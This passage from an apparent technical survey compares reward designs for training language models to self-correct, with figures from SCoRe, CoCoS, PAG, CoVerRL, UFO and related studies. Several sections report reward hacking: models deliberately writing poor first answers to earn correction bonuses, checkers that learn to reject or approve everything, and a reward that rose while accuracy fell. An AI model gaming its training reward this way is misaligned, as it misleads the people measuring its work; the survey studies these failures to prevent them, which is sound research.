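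Kumar and colleagues tried passing some of the second attempt's reward back to the first. They set the discount to 0.8 and $\alpha$ to 1, and the model still collapsed into repeating itself. If the first score also counted, as in SCoRe's main objective, the first attempt's credit was

$$r_1+0.8\,(2r_2-r_1)=0.2\,r_1+1.6\,r_2$$

Under this formula, two right answers earn 1.8, and a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1.6. The reward gave the model no incentive to get its first answer wrong, but little incentive to stop repeating that answer on the second attempt.

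### When a right first answer pays

CoCoS uses whole-trajectory credit, so its weight $\gamma$ has to balance these two dangers. Let $k$ be the chance that a right first answer is still right after revision, and $q$ the repair rate. After a right first answer the model earns $k-(1-\gamma)$ on average, and after a wrong one it earns $q$. A right first answer therefore pays only if

$$k-q>1-\gamma$$

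Cho and colleagues don't state this condition, but their results allow a rough check. After training, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 45.0% of MBPP problems right on the first attempt. Revision made a correct answer wrong on 1.8% of all problems and corrected a wrong answer on 11.0%, so $k$ is about 0.96 and $q$ about 0.20. The difference, 0.76, is above the 0.5 required when $\gamma=0.5$ but below the 1 required when $\gamma=0$.

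At $\gamma=0$ the reward is $r_2-r_1$, so a right first answer lowers the expected reward, compared with a wrong one, by the sum of the repair rate and the break rate. This penalty grows as the model gets better at repairing mistakes. Cho and colleagues observed that training with this setting often taught the model to lower its first score. At $\gamma=1$ only the second answer counts, which is the reward that had led to behaviour collapse. At $\gamma=2$ the reward is the sum of the two scores, and training became unstable, which Cho and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of telling which attempt had earned the reward.

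The same condition applies to any weighted sum of the scores. If the reward is $w_1r_1+w_2r_2$, a right first answer adds $w_1+w_2(k-q)$ to the expected reward. For the whole-trajectory bonus with $\alpha=10$, this is positive only if $k-q$ exceeds 9/11, or about 0.82. For SCoRe's trained models, $k-q$ was about 0.83 on MATH and 0.62 on HumanEval. With shared credit, a right first answer would have added almost nothing to the reward on MATH and would have lowered it on HumanEval, a problem that turn-wise credit avoided.

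The condition understates the risk, because $q$ is the repair rate for mistakes the model could not avoid. A model that could have answered correctly can instead write a mistake that is easy to fix. At $\gamma=0.5$, it would then earn close to 1, compared with about 0.5 for being right twice. CoCoS therefore still permits this exploit, although the high first-attempt accuracy suggests that the model did not learn to do this in training. Only a reward with no negative weight on the first score fully removes the incentive.

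$\gamma=0.5$ worked well. Qwen's accuracy on MBPP rose from 45.0% to 54.2% between attempts, with 55 of 500 programs repaired and 9 broken (McNemar's $z \approx 5.8$). Accuracy reached 48.6% when only the second attempt was trained, and 48.8% with a separate corrector model, which repaired about as many programs as CoCoS but broke more than three times as many.

DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B went from 48.2% to 60.4% and Llama 3.2 1B from 57.2% to 59.4%. On HumanEval and ODEX, two Python benchmarks not used in training, the three models had net gains of about 2 to 6 points.

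### Models that worsen their first answers

The clearest measured case of deliberate worsening comes from Tang and colleagues' chart-drawing model, which revises with outside feedback. They considered rewards of the form

$$R_2+\gamma R_1+\eta\,\mathbb{1}[R_2>R_1]$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are scores between 0 and 1. The last term pays a fixed bonus $\eta$ for any improvement, however small. The total reward reinforced both attempts.

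| $\gamma$ | $\eta$ | First programs that ran | First score | Second score | Repeated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91.8% | 81.8 | 83.9 | 46.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 64.5% | 66.7 | 84.3 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 96.5% | 85.0 | 85.5 | 55.6% |

With a bonus of only 0.1, the model began to write extremely poor first programs, a behavior Tang and colleagues describe as intentional. The first program's score had no weight of its own in this run, so lowering it did not reduce the reward.

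The final charts in this run were only 0.4 points better than without the bonus, and the first ones were 15 points worse. The run still did very well on the usual measures of self-correction: the net gain was 17.6 points, the model hardly ever repeated its code, and 87.5% of charts improved. Net gain is therefore a poor way to choose between models when training directly rewards net gain.

Giving the first score half weight stopped the worsening but brought the repetition back. A model could still exploit this reward by lowering its first score by 0.02 and then restoring it, which would lose 0.01 and gain 0.1. The trained model did not do this, since only 2.2% of rendered charts improved between attempts.

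Abbasloo and Cheng also report that a model in their experiments learned to give worse first answers so that it could correct them. Their final reward gives the first answer full weight. Under the payoffs above, a right first answer earns more on average than a wrong one, as long as the model's final answer is right at least as often after a right first answer as after a wrong one.

In addition to using the formula, Abbasloo and Cheng compared first-answer accuracy between training methods at the same number of steps and found no drop. On Qwen3-8B, first-answer accuracy averaged 55.6% across nine benchmarks after training, compared with 53.3% before. They also checked whether the model was simply adopting the counter-argument's answer. A version trained on the same exchange without the extra rewards did so 69% of the time, compared with about 40% for versions rewarded for judging the counter-argument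 correctly. Abbasloo and Cheng point out that a model that refused every challenge would also pass these checks, so their reward also penalises rejecting a correct challenge.

### Giving every revision the same first attempt

Tang and colleagues got their best results by training in two stages. In the first stage, all eight exchanges in a group share one first program. The current model writes that program, so improving on it gets harder as training continues.

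This arrangement makes an improvement bonus of the form $\alpha(r_2-r_1)$ unnecessary, because the bonus would leave the advantages unchanged. Adding it to $r_2$ gives a reward of $(1+\alpha)r_2-\alpha r_1$. All eight revisions share the same $r_1$, so subtracting the group's average reward removes $-\alpha r_1$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor $1+\alpha$.

In the second stage, the model writes eight complete exchanges with different first programs, and training rewards both attempts using the final score. The resulting model scored 83.7 on its first charts and 86.0 on its second, and repeated its code 21.6% of the time. When Tang and colleagues added the weight of 0.5 on the first score and the bonus of 0.1 to this stage, the model repeated its code 81.1% of the time and its score no longer rose between attempts.

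Another run mixed the two kinds of practice, using half the samples for single attempts and half for revisions of a shared first program. The resulting model repeated its code 63.0% of the time. The order of training therefore seems to matter, although each result comes from a single reported run.

These comparisons used a simplified reward. With the full reward, which adds another model's judgement of each chart, the two-stage model scored 84.8 on its second attempt. The same model trained only on single attempts scored 84.3 on its only attempt. Learning to revise clearly changed how the model behaved, but it raised the score of the final charts by only half a point.

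### Charging more for a broken answer

With the symmetric bonus, breaking a correct answer lowers the reward by $1+\alpha$, the same amount that fixing a wrong answer raises it. To make the model more careful, the reward has to fall more for breaking a correct answer than it rises for fixing a wrong one.

*Confident First, Reflective Second* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of this kind for questions about videos. The model answers from a sample of frames, can look at more frames, and then confirms or changes its answer, so it too has outside evidence. The reward is 1 for changing a wrong answer to a right one, −1.5 for changing a right answer to a wrong one, −0.2 for switching from one wrong answer to another, and 0 for keeping the first answer. A correct first attempt gets a separate reward.

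As an invented example, suppose the model assigns probability $p$ to its first answer being right. If it revises, it has a 40% chance of repairing a wrong answer and a 50% chance of breaking a right one. If the reward for a repair equals the penalty for a break, revising raises the expected reward when $0.4(1-p)>0.5p$, or when $p$ is below about 0.44. If the penalty is 1.5 times the reward, the limit falls to about 0.35. The model then learns to revise only when it has stronger doubts, so it also leaves more repairable mistakes uncorrected. This example ignores any penalty for switching between wrong answers.

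Lin and colleagues also derive the value of a right first answer when only the final answer is rewarded. It is one minus the sum of the repair and break rates, which equals $k-q$ above. A higher repair rate therefore reduces the incentive to get the first answer right. Their experiment fits this prediction. On Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos, training on the final answer raised the net gain from −0.3 to 0.5 points, while first-answer accuracy went from 60.4% to 60.3%.

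They argue that crediting each attempt separately is not enough, because updates that improve revision can still make first answers worse, since both attempts share parameters. If first-answer accuracy falls more than 10 points below a reference model's, their training program therefore gives the first attempt more weight until that accuracy recovers. Compared with rewarding only the final answer, the full method raised first-answer accuracy by 4.1 points and final accuracy by 3.7, averaged over three benchmarks. The method also includes two other safeguards, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the uneven rewards.

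### Partial credit

Small models learn little from all-or-nothing scores because their programs rarely pass every test. CoCoS instead scores a program by the share of tests it passes. If a revision passes only one of three tests where the previous version passed two, the model loses some reward, even though both versions are wrong.

Cho and colleagues compared the two scoring rules on Qwen2.5-1.5B:

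| Test | All-or-nothing score | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 45.0% → 51.2% | 45.0% → 54.2% |
| HumanEval | 24.4% → 27.4% | 29.3% → 32.3% |
| ODEX | 23.0% → 25.7% | 23.0% → 28.9% |

Partial credit gave better final programs on all three tests. On MBPP the advantage was 15 programs out of 500, which could be due to chance, but partial credit also did better on the other two tests, which makes the evidence somewhat stronger. On HumanEval the net gain between attempts was the same under both rules, so the benefit there came entirely from better first attempts.

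Partial credit rewards a program for the number of tests it passes, which can be a poor measure of how close it is to being correct. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a function that detects duplicates in a list, and one of the three tests expects False while the other two expect True. A function that always returns True would earn two thirds of the reward. The model's first program would have earned nothing because it had the wrong function name, even though its logic was right and the revision only had to change the name.

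### Paying bonuses only for correct answers

Any extra reward can teach a model to collect it without solving the problem. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which a model was learning to use a search tool and its reward was the sum of several components. The reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma's remedy was a correctness gate, which makes the extra rewards depend on a correct answer.

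*ExTra* (2026) shows formally why it helps to gate a bonus on correctness. The method adds a bonus to the GRPO advantage of unusual answers, but only if they are correct, so the bonus can never lift a wrong answer above a right one in the same group. If every answer in the group is wrong, none gets the bonus.

Wan and colleagues place no such condition on their format reward. A response with two wrong answers can still receive 0.75 for following the format, as much as it would receive for getting both answers right. Once every response follows the format, the format rewards cancel out within each group. A separate length reward may still favour some wrong responses over others.

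Even if the improvement bonus is given only when the second answer is right, the model can gain under whole-trajectory credit by getting the first answer wrong. It receives the bonus for correcting a mistake but not for giving two right answers. To remove that incentive, two right answers have to receive at least as much reward as a corrected mistake.

### Choosing a design

No experiment has compared all these designs on one model. The evidence favours assigning credit to each attempt separately where possible, and monitoring first-attempt accuracy whichever reward is used.

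| Design | What it protects against | How it can fail | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add both scores | Neglect of the first answer | The model repeats its first answer | Repair rate and repeated errors |
| Improvement bonus, turn-wise credit | Too little weight on the second attempt | It adds noise, or normalisation cancels it | Second-attempt accuracy against a run without the bonus |
| Improvement bonus, whole-trajectory credit | Repetition | The model worsens its first answers | First-attempt accuracy against the starting model |
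| Reduced reward after a right first answer, as in CoCoS | Repetition, with less pressure to worsen first answers | Easily repaired mistakes can still pay | First-attempt accuracy, and $k-q$ against $1-\gamma$ |
| Same first attempt for every revision | Credit for a lucky first answer | Repetition returns when full exchanges resume | Share of answers repeated in each stage |
| Higher cost for broken answers | Loss of right answers | The model becomes too cautious to repair mistakes | Repair rate and break rate together |
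| Partial credit | No signal when every answer fails | The model satisfies easy tests only | Share of programs that pass every test |
| Bonuses only for right final answers | Wrong answers that collect extra reward | First answers remain unprotected | Accuracy on both attempts alongside total reward |

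## Training the model to check its answer before revising

Most of the methods so far have the model answer a second time on every problem, without stating whether its first answer needs changing. A model can instead write a verdict on its first answer and revise only if the verdict is "wrong". During training, the verdict can then be scored against the answer key, as the answers are, so the model gets a separate reward for detecting errors. Models need this training because, without it, they often approve their own wrong solutions. *FABSVer* (2026) describes joint training in solving and checking as the usual remedy.

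### Answer, check, revise

In PAG (Policy as Generative Verifier), Jiang and colleagues have one model write up to three texts for each problem. The model first solves the problem. They then prompt it to check the solution step by step, explain any mistake, and end with either "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong". If the verdict is "wrong", the model writes a second answer. Otherwise, the first answer stands.

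In one of their examples, the model must find the remainder when $129^{34}+96^{38}$ is divided by 11. The first solution gives the remainder of $8^2=64$ as 10, although the subtraction written beside it, 64 − 55, equals 9. In the written check, the model reworks this step and gets 9.

Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is right, and each check gets a reward of 1 if its verdict agrees with the answer key. PAG credits each turn separately, so a check gets no reward for the answer that follows it. PAG also uses the improvement bonus and normalises answers and checks separately, which together added only half a point to final accuracy. Training starts from an instruction-tuned model and uses no worked examples of correction and no KL penalty.

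On MATH500, a 500-problem test drawn from MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with PAG scored 62.2% on its first answers and 65.2% after revision. Plain two-attempt training reached 64.0% and SCoRe 63.9%. Because PAG can write three texts per problem, Jiang and colleagues also trained a plain model to make three attempts at every problem, and it reached 64.5%. PAG scored 0.7 points higher than this model, a difference of three to four problems.

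PAG also had the highest final accuracy on Llama 3 8B (36.7%, up from 35.1% on first answers) and on Qwen2.5-7B averaged over four tests (38.3%, up from 36.3%). SCoRe improved more between first and final answers on both models, so PAG's lead came from better first answers.

PAG improved the model's checks much more than its answers. After PAG, the 1.5-billion-parameter model judged 81.7% of its own answers correctly, compared with 30.3% for the base model and 8.2% for the SCoRe-trained one. But these low baselines make the improvement look larger than it is. The base model accepted 52.9% of its right answers and rejected only 4.4% of its wrong ones, so it too probably often gave no readable verdict. A better baseline is a checker that approves every answer. It would score 62.2% on the PAG-trained model's answers, about 19 points below the model's own checks. For Qwen2.5-7B, PAG's checks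 scored 90.7%, and approving every answer would score 80.3%.

Practice in checking seems to help with solving too. When Jiang and colleagues trained only the checks, on fresh answers from the current model, accuracy rose both before and after revision, though less than with full PAG. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) makes checking a separate task, in which the model is rewarded only for judging solutions. For a larger model, *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes switching to checking practice when solving stops improving, and reports that training then converges faster.

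### Why better checks added so little

PAG's 1.5-billion-parameter model revises only the answers it flags as wrong, and its gain was small partly because it failed to fix about two thirds or more of the errors it flagged. It flagged 65.8% of its wrong answers and 8.8% of its right ones, or about 124 of 189 and 27 of 311 on a set of 500 problems. Revision produced a net gain of 15 problems. If the model broke none of the 27 right answers, it fixed 15 of the 124 wrong ones, or 12%. If it broke all 27, it fixed 42, or 34%.

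Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published enough detail in *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning* to calculate the repair share exactly. Their models write the answer, the verdict and any revision in one response. To build training examples, they sampled 50 answers to each problem, kept verdicts that agreed with the answer key, and collected successful revisions of wrong answers. They also told the model that some of its right answers were wrong, and kept the revisions that were still right.

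Those last examples prepare the model for cases where it flags a correct answer as wrong. Adding 60,000 of them reduced the share of such answers that a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned on mathematics revised into incorrect ones, from 45.0% to 36.1%.

The table compares PAG's two Qwen models with this Llama model and a Qwen model trained by the same group. The repair shares and the last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

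| | PAG, Qwen2.5-1.5B | PAG, Qwen2.5-7B | Self-rewarding, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Self-rewarding, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-answer accuracy | 62.2% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 37.1% |
| Wrong answers flagged | 65.8% | 76.4% | 47.6% | 76.4% |
| Right answers flagged | 8.8% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 30.0% |
| Flagged wrong answers repaired | 12–34% | 13–44% | 42% | 15% |
| Net gain (points) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
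| Net gain if every verdict were right | 4.6–12.9 | 2.6–8.7 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| Net gain if every revision succeeded | 24.9 | 15.1 | 11.5 | 48.1 |

Better revisions could help three of the four models far more than better verdicts could. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the exception because it missed more than half of its errors but corrected a good share of those it caught.

The estimates for perfect verdicts assume that the model could repair the errors it now misses as easily as those it flags. Xiong and colleagues tested this assumption on the Llama model by replacing its verdicts with correct ones from the answer key. The net gain rose to 9.7 points, close to the estimated 9.4. The last row is an upper limit that no real model would reach, because some of the problems are too hard for it.

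### How training can ruin the check

Jiang and colleagues changed parts of PAG to see which were necessary. In one version, the model still checked its answer but revised it whatever the verdict. Behaviour collapse returned, and the share of answers that changed fell quickly. This may be because copying the first answer earns a reward 62% of the time when the model revises every answer. In PAG, the model revises only the answers it flags as wrong, and about 18% of those are actually right, so copying would rarely earn a reward.

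In another version, rewards from later turns also reached the check, and the model learned to call every answer wrong. A "correct" verdict ends the exchange, while a "wrong" one leads to another answer and another chance of reward. A short calculation shows how strong this incentive is. Let $p$ be the probability that the first answer is right, $k$ the chance that a right answer survives revision, and $q$ the chance that revision repairs a wrong one. Leaving out the improvement bonus, the two verdicts earn on average

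$$\text{"correct"}: \; p \qquad\qquad \text{"wrong"}: \; (1-p) + pk + (1-p)q$$

The "wrong" verdict therefore earns more whenever

$$p < \frac{1+q}{2+q-k}$$

With $k=0.95$ and $q=0.2$, the limit is 0.96, so the model gains by calling an answer wrong unless it is at least 96% sure that the answer is right. As the model gets better at preserving right answers, it loses less reward by calling one wrong. With turn-wise credit, only the accuracy of the verdict counts, so the limit is 0.5.

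Rewarding only the last text in the exchange caused the opposite failure, in which the model learned to approve every answer. Flagging an error earned no reward unless the revision succeeded, and before training, revision slightly lowered the model's accuracy, from 53.2% to 52.4%. Improving the first answer and approving it was easier, and this is the familiar policy of answering well and then repeating the answer, with a verdict added.

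Removing only the first answer's reward, while crediting that answer with the reward for the check, made the first answers worse. The model could write almost anything, correctly call it wrong, and then solve the problem on the second attempt. All three failures come from crediting one text with a reward that depends on another text, or from leaving a text without its own reward.

### One reward for the trace or one for each step

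After fine-tuning models on S2R's traces of attempts and checks, Ma and colleagues tried two forms of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems.

The outcome-level version gives the whole trace +1 if its last solution is right and −1 if not. The process-level version scores every step separately, giving +1 to a correct solution or a check with a correct verdict and −1 to any other step. The baseline for a step is the average reward of steps with the same record of successes and failures before them. For example, a second attempt that follows a wrong answer and an accurate check is compared only with other steps in that position.

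Accuracy on MATH500 was:

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | Process-level RL | Outcome-level RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 49.6% | 53.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 51.2% | 61.2% | 65.4% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 81.6% | 83.4% | 84.4% |

The two versions differ by at most seven problems out of 500, too few to show which is better. Reinforcement learning added between 1.8 and 5.4 points to the fine-tuned models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained much more from fine-tuning, 30.6 points, but part of that gain probably comes from learning to state answers properly. Xiong and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 65.4% on the same test.

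Training with either process-level or outcome-level rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at correcting wrong answers and less likely to change correct answers to wrong ones. Process-level rewards raised the overall accuracy of its checks more, while outcome-level rewards consistently raised the share of errors it caught and the share of approved answers that were correct. Both shares directly affect the final answer.

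Rewarding only the final solution worked for Ma and colleagues, although a similar reward ruined PAG's checks. They started from a model that could already check answers and used a KL penalty to keep it near that starting point. PAG did neither. Either difference might explain the results, but no experiment has tested them separately.

The way a model checks also matters. Models tend to check an answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results. Ma and colleagues tested this method on first answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it accepted 91% of right answers and rejected 57% of wrong ones. Checks that examined the answer without solving the problem again accepted 83% and rejected 68%. The researchers used the second method for training because it was less biased towards accepting answers.

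But a more balanced check isn't always more useful. For a model that is right 80% of the time, checking without solving again would flag about 23 more wrong answers per 1,000 problems, but also about 67 more right ones. It would raise final accuracy only if the model repaired flagged errors at about three times the rate at which it broke flagged right answers.

Xiong and colleagues also rewarded only the final answer in their reinforcement learning stage, and the model became more likely to approve its answers. On MATH500, the share of right answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted rose from 93.0% to 98.6%. The share of wrong answers that it rejected rose from 47.7% to 56.4% by step 100, then fell to 47.6% by step 220. Reinforcement learning raised first-answer accuracy from 72.6% to 75.8%, but the net gain from correction slipped from 4.6 to 4.4 points.

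The model reached a final accuracy of 80.2%, solving only four more problems than the same model trained on single attempts, which reached 79.4%. The advantage was larger on harder tests, with 43.4% against 39.5% on OlympiadBench and 38.4% against 33.1% on Minerva Math.

A larger reward for correction taught one model to get its first answers wrong. Xiong and colleagues raised the reward to 1.5 when a right final answer followed a wrong first one, and left it at 1 when both were right. After 150 steps, the model scored 18.6% on its first answers and 77.6% on its final ones. Training the model to judge its first answer does not prevent this, because the model can easily flag errors it has learned to make for the reward.

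### Checks that explain the error

A right-or-wrong label can teach a model to reject an answer, but it doesn't show where the mistake is. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) train a model to find mistakes by using a second copy of it as a teacher. The teacher receives the problem, the attempt and a reference solution, because a model that can't find a flaw by itself can often find it by comparing the attempt with a reference solution. The student receives only the problem and the attempt, both in training and in use. It writes a verdict and an explanation, and training moves its probabilities for that text closer to the teacher's. Training also rewards correct verdicts.

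The test used mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of 32 tries ("hard") or never ("hardest"). The untrained model answered, and the trained checker gave it feedback for up to 20 rounds. Final accuracy was 27.4% on the hard problems and 5.5% on the hardest. Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size, scored 17.8% and 2.7% without a checker. Training the checker on verdicts alone helped only slightly, and training it simply to imitate the teacher's explanations did not help.

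On the hardest problems from a science benchmark, accuracy rose from 1.5% without checks to 21.0%. Untrained checks reached 2.1%.

A further experiment supports the idea that models need training to repair errors as well as to detect them. Wu and Raghunathan took the verdicts from the answer key, so every verdict was right, and varied only the explanation. Knowing where the error was made it easier to fix. On the hard problems, explanations from the untrained checker added 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution appeared to be incorrect, and explanations from the trained checker added another 3.2.

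This checker has different weights from the model that writes the answers, so the setup is closer to the separate corrector of Welleck and colleagues than to intrinsic self-correction. But training with the checker's feedback can also improve the answering model itself. Wu and Raghunathan took a version of that model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it further with the checker's feedback between attempts. The accuracy of its first answers, written without feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same amount of additional ordinary reinforcement learning produced no gain.

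Most of that improvement didn't depend on the trained checker. Across both sets of problems, first-answer accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the model gave itself feedback during training, and to 31.2% with the trained checker. The checker made more difference after 20 rounds, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% without it.

Catching errors earlier may avoid some of the difficulty of repairing a finished answer. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026), a small trained component judges each candidate step as the model writes, and the model samples another step when the component rejects one. The model itself stays unchanged. Compared with a single pass, this method raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 5.4 to 10.1 points and used 21% to 40% more tokens.

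### Training without an answer key

All these methods need an answer key to score the verdicts in training. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) replace the answer key with a majority vote. The model writes 32 answers to a problem, and the most common one serves as a provisional label. Training on the majority answer alone also reinforces mistakes that the answers share. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B this way, the proportion of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80% as the model's answers became more alike.

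CoVerRL uses the model's checks to filter the votes. The model checks up to eight solutions that reach the majority answer, and the problem stays in training only if the model approves more than half of them. To train the model to check answers, the method treats the majority answer as right and the rarest answer as wrong, with equal numbers of each. The model also revises the answers it flagged, and a revision earns a reward if it matches the majority answer.

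| Model, MATH500 | Voting alone: first → final | CoVerRL: first → final | Check accuracy before → after CoVerRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.1% → 65.0% | 69.0% → 71.9% | 55.8% → 81.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.6% → 52.2% | 55.9% → 59.3% | 57.0% → 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8% → 74.2% | 76.8% → 79.6% | 54.0% → 86.5% |

The net gains of about 3 points match PAG's on the same test, although CoVerRL never used the right answers. The checks were also more accurate than approving every answer, by about 10 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 21 for Llama. They carried over less reliably to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where Llama's check accuracy fell from 56.9% to 55.2%.

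When Pan and colleagues froze the checking ability of Qwen3-1.7B, revision left its accuracy unchanged at 64.6%. The written reasoning in the checks also mattered. Without the model's extended thinking, the checks shrank from over 500 tokens to almost nothing within 100 training steps and became less accurate.

Simply combining PAG with majority voting failed. On Llama 3.2 3B, the model came to reject every answer, and final accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero. Pan and colleagues attribute this to unbalanced training data, because solutions that reach the majority answer resemble one another while wrong ones vary widely. CoVerRL balances the two kinds of solutions, but it also replaces PPO with GRPO, so we can't tell from the comparison which change prevented the failure.

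When a model's own verdicts provide the reward for its answers, the opposite bias appears, and the model accepts answers too readily. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls this "always-yes collapse". When checking, the model tends to miss the same mistakes it makes when solving, and training can raise the reward by making the checks more lenient as well as by improving the answers. CoVerRL is less exposed because it uses the verdicts only to choose which problems to keep. Even so, by the end of training, Qwen3-1.7B accepted about half of the wrong answers its checks were meant to filter out.

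## Training on retries after the model is told it failed

In the methods so far, the model had to decide for itself whether its first answer needed changing. Other methods tell the model after each wrong answer that it failed, and train it to do better on the next try. The model then only has to correct the error, not detect it, so scores obtained this way don't measure intrinsic self-correction. The training is still relevant if it makes the model better at answering or revising without the message.

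### What a failure message is worth

In the earlier formula for net gain, a truthful failure message sets $w$, the share of wrong answers flagged, to 1 and $f$, the share of right answers flagged, to 0. That leaves

$$\Delta(t1,t2) = (1-a)\,s$$

which can't be negative. Even a model that ignores its first answer now gains. In the earlier invented test of easy and hard problems, answering afresh produced no net gain, but retrying only after wrong answers raises accuracy from 50% to 59%.

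Models may also treat the failure message as an instruction to change their answer, without considering whether the message is true. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chemistry model was told its answer was wrong whether or not it was. At three stages of training, the model abandoned between 22% and 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones.

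Most methods that train on failure messages end the exchange at the first right answer, so they never train the model to leave a right answer alone. Suppose a model is right half the time and corrects 12% of its errors when told it failed. If it retries only after failures, its accuracy rises by 6 points. If it received the same message after every answer and changed 22% of its right answers to wrong ones, its accuracy would fall by 5 points overall.

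### Practising several attempts

Multi-attempt reinforcement learning, which appeared in March 2025, gives the model several tries at a mathematics problem and feedback after each wrong one. The reward is +1 if any attempt is right, −0.5 if all are wrong but follow the required format, and −1 otherwise. A second attempt raised the score of a small model trained this way from 45.6% to 52.5%, but raised the score of the same model trained on single attempts only from 42.3% to 43.2%.

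The second attempt therefore repaired about 13% of the first model's errors and under 2% of the other's. This large difference doesn't show that the first model learned from its mistakes, since the model in the invented test repairs 18% of its errors just by answering again. The training may mainly have stopped the first model from repeating itself. The 3.3-point advantage on the first attempt doesn't depend on a failure message, so it is the part of the gain that would remain in ordinary use.

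Liu and colleagues found that very little feedback is enough. Their method, UFO (Unary Feedback as Observation), adds only a phrase such as "try again" after a wrong answer, and the exact wording made little difference. A right answer on try $n$ earns $0.5^n$, so early success pays more. A penalty of

$$\lambda\left(1-\frac{E}{T}\right)$$

discourages repetition, where $E$ is the number of distinct answers, $T$ is the number of tries and $\lambda$ sets the strength. This schedule cut the number of tries by roughly 10% compared with a constant reward, without lowering the success rate.

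Across five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, UFO raised success within five tries on mathematics problems by 5.5 to 10.9 points over single-attempt training. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, went from 79.7% to 88.5%. Gains on some other tests are weaker evidence of better reasoning. The same model rose from 66.8% to 85.2% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that is told after each wrong try and never repeats an answer is certain to find the right option within four tries.

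Liu and colleagues also removed the phrase at test time, and the model still did better than one trained with a blank prompt. A request for another try still signaled failure, though, because the exchange ended at the first right answer. When given a single try, models trained for one, five or ten tries performed similarly throughout training. But in a separate comparison of their best checkpoints, the models trained on several tries did better on the first try.

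### Rewarding only the reflection

In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) trained models to reflect on a failed attempt before retrying. When a model fails a task, they tell it that it failed and ask for a short reflection on what went wrong. The model then tries again with that reflection in its input. If the retry succeeds, they use GRPO to reinforce only the reflection's tokens, setting the advantages of all other tokens to zero. They aimed to teach models to reflect well in general rather than to do one specific task.

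The experiments covered two tasks and models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In function calling, the model has to choose a software tool and fill in its inputs, matching the reference answer exactly. In Countdown, it has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Given 4, 73, 4 and 23, it can make 76 as 4 × (4 × 23 − 73). A program can check a Countdown answer from the problem alone, so it could also give the model accurate failure messages on that task after deployment.

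The averages below, calculated from the published scores, cover four models on function calling and six on Countdown:

| Task | First try, before → after training | Second try, before → after training | Failures repaired, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 52.9% → 60.6% | 56.3% → 65.3% | 7.4% → 11.9% |
| Countdown | 14.6% → 26.9% | 19.4% → 35.5% | 5.7% → 11.7% |

Training made the models better at using a second try, but higher first-try accuracy accounts for most of the rise in second-try accuracy, about 87% on function calling and 77% on Countdown. The largest change was in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose first-try accuracy on Countdown went from 6.0% to 34.9%. With two tries each, the trained Qwen2-7B slightly outscored the untrained Qwen2-72B on function calling, 77.3% to 76.6%.

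Bensal and colleagues' other tests give little support to their suggestion that learning to reflect improved the models' reasoning more generally. Scores on GSM8K and MATH mostly stayed within a point of where they started, and the Qwen2.5-7B model trained on Countdown lost about two points on each. These results show that the training did little damage, but they also suggest that what the models learned was specific to the task. A reflection can contain part of a solution, so rewarding it may teach the task indirectly.

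The study also doesn't compare its models with ones trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts. Its first-try gains therefore show that the training worked, but not that reflection caused the gains. The method didn't work for every model on every task. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, improved on Countdown but failed to learn self-correction on function calling.

### Carrying the lesson back to the first answer

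Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, studied models that receive written critiques during training but not when deployed. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts improved the second answer but did little for the first, because the model had learned to use critiques and would have none in deployment.

Their remedy, called self-distillation, treats the revised answer as if the model had written it in response to the original problem. The update is

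$$\big(\hat{r}(\hat{y}_2,y^*)-\bar{r}_1\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\hat{y}_2|x)$$

where $\bar{r}_1$ is the average score of the first attempts in the group. The probability is conditioned only on the problem $x$, so the update makes a good revision more likely as a first answer.

The choice of baseline can determine whether the model learns from its revisions. Suppose one of four first attempts is right and, after critiques, all four revisions are right. If the baseline is the revisions' average reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Using the first attempts' average of 0.25 instead gives each revision an advantage of 0.75. The update is slightly biased because the revisions came from a different prompt, but Song and colleagues found that correcting for this added enough noise to make training worse.

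They also trained models to predict the critique, which lets a model write its own at inference time. Both methods beat ordinary single-attempt GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

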